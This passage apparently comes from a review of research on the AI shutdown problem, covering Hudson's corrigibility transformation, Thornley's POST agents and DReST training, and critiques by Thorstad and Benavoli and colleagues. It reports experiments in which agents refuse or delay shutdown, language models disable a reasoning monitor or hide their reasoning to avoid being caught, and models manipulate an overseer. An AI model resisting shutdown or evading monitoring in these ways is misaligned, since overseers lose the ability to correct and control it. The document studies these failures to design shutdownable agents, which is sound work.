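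Hudson first tested the method in a grid world where an agent has to cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32. Each tile shuts the agent down 90 percent of the time, and the agent can disable each by pressing a button. One tile represents proper shutdown requests, which some of the agents could also refuse. The other represents improper ones, which the agent is meant to disable. These are the results from 64 training runs, with both tiles active at the start:

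| Training | Disabled the proper tile | Refused a proper request | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11% | 78% | 6% |
| Reward of 128 for accepting shutdown | 11% | 75% | 9% |
| No ability to refuse | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 3% | 0% | 89% |

The transformed agents accepted nearly every request they received. When both tiles were off, they always reached the goal. Most of the agents that couldn't refuse disabled the tile (third row), which supports Hudson's argument for letting agents refuse.

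The comparison with the reward of 128 is less informative. That reward is four times the value of the goal, so those agents should have learned to seek shutdown, but they mostly refused it. All the agents had first practised only actions that refuse shutdown, and this group evidently didn't train for long enough to discover the larger reward. The transformation gives its bonus at every step, which makes it easier to learn, but the experiment doesn't show how it compares with a reward for shutdown that agents have fully learned.

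In the second experiment, agents earned a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit they picked. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, standard agents rejected 95 percent of updates and transformed agents accepted 98 percent. Agents that couldn't refuse updates picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, compared with 7.8 for standard agents, and also picked fewer ripe fruits. Giving agents a large reward for being updated worked almost as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, with 96 percent of updates accepted. Where fruit was scarce, agents offered the reward accepted 74 percent, compared with 95 percent for transformed agents.

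A revised version of the paper adds a test with three language models. Hudson gave them 64 programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, told them to cheat, and warned them that another model would monitor their reasoning. In two of the three versions of the prompt, they could also switch off the monitor. Hudson told them in one of these to pass the tests without getting caught, and in the other to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it.

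| Model | Disabled the monitor, told not to get caught | Disabled the monitor, transformed goal | Hid its reasoning, told not to get caught | Hid its reasoning, transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% | 46.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |

The drop in disabling is weak evidence, because the second prompt directly told the models not to do it. The drop in hiding is more interesting, since neither prompt forbade hiding. But the second prompt also left out the instruction to avoid getting caught, and that omission could explain the change even if the transformation had no effect. None of these models had been trained on transformed rewards.

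Such rewards might not give a language model a goal in Hudson's sense. In a comment under *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, the forum post that became the paper, Hudson replied that the rewards consistently reinforce corrigible behaviour whether or not a model is directed at a goal.

### When a press is likely

Neither construction makes an agent respond sensibly to signs that people are about to stop it. Suppose the agent at the building site can dig a long trench or do a short repair. If people stop it halfway through the trench, it leaves a dangerous hole.

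| Job | Value if nobody presses | Value if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|
| Dig the trench | 10 | −20 |
| Do the short repair | 4 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 4 |

An agent that weighted the two columns by the actual chance of a press would dig the trench if that chance were below about 19 percent, and otherwise do the repair. Wentworth and Lorell's agent always does the repair, even if the chance is one in a million, because the shutdown subagent vetoes the trench. As one of the two researchers said in the discussion, the probability the whole agent appears to assign to a press mostly reflects the subagents' bargaining power, not the evidence.

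If its original goal values the jobs as in the first column, Hudson's agent always chooses to dig the trench. It values the trench at 10 even while an operator is reaching for the button, because it estimates that value as if it will refuse to stop. When the request arrives, it stops at once and leaves the trench open.

Hudson suggests that designers can make shutdown harmless by choosing a suitable goal to transform. A penalty for harm after a shutdown wouldn't work, because no shutdown occurs in the world that Q describes. The goal would have to penalise open trenches whether or not anyone stops the work, so the designers would need to know in advance which unfinished jobs are dangerous.

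## Agents that compare only futures of equal length

The agents in the last section accept shutdown because designers fix the agents' assumptions about a button or an update. The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes an agent that ranks two futures only if it runs for the same length of time in both. He reached this idea by asking which ordinary assumptions about preferences give an agent a motive to interfere with its shutdown button, and then looking for one that designers could drop.

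### Why a useful agent cares about its button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 percent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 percent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 percent if it tries to cause one. Thornley's first theorem is that an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects to happen after one. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause a press.

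Soares and colleagues had proved similar results for expected-utility maximisers. Thornley's theorem also covers agents without a utility function, as long as they meet six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
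- It doesn't mind if probability moves between prospects it is indifferent between.
- It predicts what it would choose later and uses the prediction to choose now.
- It is indifferent between two futures that differ only in what it tried to do to the button.

The last condition means the attempt itself doesn't matter to the agent. The three options then differ only in the chance that the button is pressed, so an agent that wants the button to stay up picks the option with a 10 percent chance.

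The agent would leave the button alone if it had no preference about whether the button was pressed, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down after making 5 paperclips and carrying on to make 8. If it cares about paperclips, it prefers 9 to 8, so it prefers carrying on to make 9 over shutting down after 5, which gives it a reason to block the button. If the extra paperclip came before shutdown instead, the agent would have a reason to cause a press.

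The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose an agent will gain 10 if nobody has pressed the button ten steps from now, and can lower the chance of a press by 40 percentage points. An agent that discounts the future by 10 percent per step will give up as much as 1.4 now to lower that chance, while one that discounts by 50 percent per step will give up at most 0.004. Agents that plan far ahead are more useful, but they will also give up more to control the button.

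### Futures that the agent does not rank

The paperclip argument assumes the agent's preferences are complete, so that whenever it has no preference between two options, slightly improving one of them creates a preference. Thornley (2025) drops this assumption in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before the agent shuts down. An agent satisfies "Preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST) if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths.

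Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. In his ice cream example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No single utility scale can describe these choices, because pistachio would have to be worth the same as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips would have to be worth more than plain mint.

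Enough raisins in the mint might make this person choose pistachio every time. A POST agent's lack of preference is more extreme, because making either option better or worse never leads it to prefer one length to another. Offered 5 paperclips in a short life or a million in a long one, it chooses at random.

Thornley proposes POST as a third line of defence, in case designers fail both to give an agent the right goal and to train it not to resist shutdown. Those two aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent that avoids early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying the user isn't. POST doesn't require any particular goal, so even an agent that wants only paperclips can satisfy it. Trainers can also easily observe how long an agent ran.

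### Paying to delay shutdown

An agent that chooses at random between lengths would resist shutdown half the time if it knew exactly how long it would run after each action. In the real world, an agent that disables its button may still lose power, and one that leaves the button alone may run for years. Its actions change the probabilities of the lengths but rarely rule any of them out. For such cases, Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule he calls Neutrality+.

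Let u(X | l) be the expected utility of option X if the agent runs for length l. In the version given by Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the rule applies to options X and Y that leave the same finite set L of lengths possible. The agent chooses X over Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where both sums run over the lengths in L. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the option. Neutrality+ leaves these probabilities out, so the agent gets no credit for making a favourable length more likely. The length of its life is the channel it ignores.

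A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a test in which an AI drafts a speech for a mayor. The AI has a 60 percent chance of shutting down early and a 40 percent chance of shutting down late. It can spend some of its time changing these chances to 30 and 70 percent, but this makes the speech worse whether it shuts down early or late.

| Choice | Score if shutdown comes early | Score if it comes late | Expected score | Sum under Neutrality+ |
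|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 4 | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Pay to delay shutdown | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 11 |

Unlike an ordinary maximiser, a neutral agent won't pay to delay shutdown, even if paying would raise the chance of a late shutdown from 1 to 99 percent.

The agent declines because the delay makes the speech worse at each length. If the delay did not affect the speech, both sums would be 13 and the rule would not favor either option. If the action that delays shutdown also gave the AI better sources, and so raised the scores to 5 and 10, the AI would take it. It would also take the action if the scores changed to 3 and 11, because the sum would rise to 14. A weaker condition, called Neutrality, does not settle this last case, because it only requires the agent to choose an option that is better at some length and at least as good at every other. Neither condition forbids interfering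 with shutdown, so designers have to make sure that interference lowers the agent's scores, as they do with the fixed-point rule in the paperclip game.

The sum has the same form as in causal indifference, so here too the scale of the utilities replaces the actual odds. Cullen and colleagues note that the agent treats the distribution of lengths as fixed but not necessarily uniform. In the formula, however, the weights don't respond to signs that people are about to press the button.

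### Careless of its own survival

An agent that ignores the length of its life has no reason to protect itself from fatal accidents. Suppose a delivery robot has a 50 percent chance of breaking down for good early in the day. It delivers 2 parcels if it breaks down and 10 if it doesn't. Checking its brakes would lower the chance of a breakdown to 1 percent but leave time for one fewer parcel either way.

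| Choice | Parcels in a short life | Parcels in a long life | Expected parcels | Sum under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the check | 2 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Check the brakes | 1 | 9 | 8.92 | 10 |

If a breakdown counts as the end of a trajectory, the robot skips the check and delivers almost 3 parcels fewer on average.

Designers could decide that only a press of the button ends a trajectory. A robot that broke down would then still have a long trajectory, but would deliver few parcels in it. If the button is not pressed, skipping the brake check is worth 6 parcels and doing it is worth 8.92. If the button is pressed before any breakdown, skipping the check is worth 2 parcels and doing it is worth 1. The totals are 8 for skipping and 9.92 for checking, so the robot checks its brakes. But if the operators had to stop the robot by cutting its power, it would treat the power cut like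 any other breakdown and have a reason to prevent it.

The robot also has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button, because the button affects only how long it runs. Thornley concentrates on shutdown and doesn't try to secure such repairs or most of the other requirements of corrigibility.

The formula has another weakness because it conditions on the length. Suppose the agent can again play the lottery that pays 100 with a probability of 1 percent, and operators might stop it early or late whatever it does. Ordinary work is worth 10 at each length, so its sum is 20. If the agent plays the lottery and arranges to shut down early whenever it loses, a late shutdown implies that it won. The late term alone is then 100, so the agent gives up its work for a plan that yields 1 on average. This is again the problem of managing the news. Calculating each term under an intervention on the length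 would lower the plan's sum to 2. The weaker Neutrality condition doesn't favor the plan, because the plan is worse than ordinary work if the agent shuts down early.

### Training an agent to choose at random

Ordinary training tends to produce an agent that always takes the action with the most reward. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, instead trained simple agents to choose at random between futures of different lengths. The agents collected coins on a grid with a button that delayed shutdown. In one such grid, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the default shutdown, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4.

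The agent plays the same grid many times, without remembering what it did before. In round i, its reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here k is the number of available lengths, a is how many times the agent chose its current length in earlier rounds, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect at that length, makes the best short trajectory and the best long trajectory equally rewarding. The researchers call this scheme Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

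Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. In the second round, the first factor is about 0.95 if the agent repeats its earlier length and 1.05 if it switches. By the tenth round, an agent that has always chosen the same length has a factor of 0.62 if it repeats that length and 1.61 if it switches. The agent would get the most reward by alternating, but it can't remember its last choice, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected reward over several rounds chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible at each.

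They measure these two properties separately. Neutrality, as a score, is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length:

−Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l).

With two lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is

Σ P(l) × E[C | l] / max E[C | l],

where C is the value of the coins collected and the maximum is over all policies. An agent that always takes the coin worth 4 has a usefulness of 1 and a neutrality of 0. One that takes each coin half the time scores 1 on both measures, although it collects only 3 on average.

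The first experiments used a basic learning algorithm, and each agent learned only a single grid. Cullen and colleagues used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 grids with new layouts. They compared DReST with a reward equal to the value of the coins.

| Training | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0 |
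| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

An agent that chose one of two lengths 79 percent of the time would have a neutrality of about 0.74, so these agents were still some way from choosing evenly. Cullen and colleagues were surprised by the DReST agents' higher usefulness, since the ordinary agents had been more useful on the training grids. They suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely. Usefulness compares an agent only with the best policy for the length it chose, so the table doesn't show that the DReST agents collected more coins.

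### From coins to language models

Cullen and colleagues also used DReST to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of such grids. In 1,000 new examples, the model chose the best short option 564 times and the best long option the other 436 times. They then gave the model the option of influencing a human overseer, which would increase its expected reward but reduce human oversight. The DReST model took this option 47 percent of the time, while a model with ordinary training took it 91 percent of the time. The 47 percent is hard to interpret because a model that had only learned to choose at random would take the option about half the time.

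The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test. The researchers fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts in which each choice led to a known length, then tested them on 500 prompts like the one about the mayor's speech, where the models could pay to change the chances. Both models had learned to choose almost exactly evenly between lengths, so a general habit of choosing at random would have led them to pay about half the time.

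| Model | Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | Prompts where paying was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after training | 23% | 0% |

Both models moved well below 50 percent, which supports Thornley's prediction that training on POST encourages neutrality. A fully neutral model would never pay, but these models would still pay in roughly a quarter of cases if they sampled answers from their probabilities. They would almost never pay if they always gave the most likely answer.

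Further prompts varied how influencing shutdown affected the model's work. Qwen tended to influence shutdown if this improved its work at each length, was close to indifferent if it made no difference to the work, and weakly avoided it if it made the work worse, as neutrality predicts. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its work at each length, so it may have learned to avoid the option rather than to ignore the probabilities. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models only with the original ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of DReST from that of fine-tuning on similar prompts with an ordinary reward. The prompts also included every score and probability, and the models only had to pick an answer. The researchers plan to test the method on agents that carry out tasks on computers.

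### Can traders exploit the agent?

Philosophers have long argued that incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable. Suppose an agent faces a short life with 5 paperclips, and a trader offers to exchange it for a long life with 8. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers a short life with 4 paperclips for the long one, and the agent may accept again. It ends up with 4 paperclips, although it would always choose a short life with 5 over a short life with 4. This series of trades is called a money pump. An agent that foresaw it might complete its preferences to protect itself, and would then no longer satisfy POST.

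Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and keep to it. In this example, an agent that had given up a short life with 5 paperclips would refuse any short life with fewer. Some philosophers, including Johan Gustafsson, consider this irrational because a preference between two options shouldn't depend on what happened earlier. Thornley answers that designers need to know only whether an agent can behave this way, and it clearly can. His argument still requires them to train the agent to keep to its plans. He adds that a POST agent's preferences are complete in deployment, where its uncertain options leave the same lengths possible.

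But an agent that follows Neutrality+ can lose in a different way. Like a causally indifferent agent, it accepts bad bets on when it will shut down. Sticking to a plan doesn't help, because accepting these bets follows from the agent's own rule.

### What happens when someone asks

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that Thornley's theorem is valid but doubts that it shows much about danger. He asks whether it would be hard to design a competent agent that stops on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. In Thornley's model, nobody asks the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something unpleasant it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Knowing what the dog wants to eat isn't enough to predict what it will do after a command.

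Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. A request could change the agent's decision in two ways. It is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about the harm may now prefer to stop. The agent may also care about respecting requests, but then it would no longer be indifferent between futures that differ only in whether it tampered with the button, which would violate the last of Thornley's six conditions.

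The first possibility uses the reasoning of the off-switch game, so it has the same limits. Thornley replies to the second that designers may fail to instil such respect, and that training an aversion to tampering is hard. Thorstad thinks this reply assumes too much, because an agent that doesn't always do what people want is still far from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

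Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence weak. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, three models from 2025 were given a list of maths problems and warned that the next one would trigger their shutdown. They kept working in 88 to 95 percent of trials. Asking them to allow the shutdown lowered the rate to 2 percent or less in two of the models, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad argues that a single harmless task can't show what agents would do in a catastrophe, a limit that also applies to the reassuring results.

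If agents will usually stop on request, POST's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. In a grid where pressing the delay button gives access to more coins, a neutral agent still presses it only half the time, however many coins there are. Its loss can be arbitrarily large even though it gets a perfect score for usefulness.

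Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can also be useful in that sense, because in an uncertain world they act like maximisers who are sure they can't affect when they shut down. This answers the objection about random choice, but the agent still loses value by ignoring the channel. In the speech example, the neutral agent gives up half a point, and it would give up about 300 if the late speech were worth 1,000. The loss is greatest when the agent has to secure more running time itself, because otherwise operators who want the better speech can let it run for longer.

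Thorstad's criticism weakens the case for treating resistance as the default, but POST is meant for agents that have failed to learn to respect requests. Designers would have to weigh the chance of such a failure against the work a neutral agent leaves undone. Cullen and colleagues also say POST may be as hard to instil reliably as good goals, which would make it a poor fallback. They plan to test this.

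### Obedience that no task can outweigh

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) drop a different assumption in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They prove Thornley's results again for a robot that learns a person's preferences about tasks and about shutdown, when neither set of preferences depends on the other. The robot's utility is then the value of the task plus a separate value for shutting down or staying on. The second value is the same whatever the person says, so it can't make the robot shut down when told to and stay on otherwise.

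The value of shutting down therefore has to depend on the instruction, but a finite value may still not be enough. If obeying a request to stop is worth 100 and each paperclip is worth 1, the robot will disobey for 101 paperclips. This follows from the Archimedean property, by which enough of a small good always outweighs a larger one. Benavoli and colleagues drop this property and use a lexicographic utility, so the robot compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. No number of paperclips can then justify evading shutdown. Nayebi gets a similar result with finite weights, but only because the value of the task has a limit.

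Benavoli and colleagues study incomplete preferences in the human, whereas Thornley studies them in the agent. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. Someone who can't compare the answers but has to choose may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot will then model her as less than fully rational, which can weaken its reason to defer to her. They propose letting people say that they can't compare the answers.

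Benavoli and colleagues conclude that lexical priority for the shutdown instruction solves the shutdown problem, but this largely depends on what the priority covers. If the robot ranks only obedience to the instruction it receives, it obeys equally well whether a person says "stop" or "carry on". The task then breaks the tie, so the robot has a reason to talk the person out of saying "stop". If the robot must instead maximize its chance of obeying under uncertainty, it would give up any amount of useful work to make a missed instruction very slightly less likely. A neutral agent has the opposite fault, since it would not give up even one paperclip to keep the button working.
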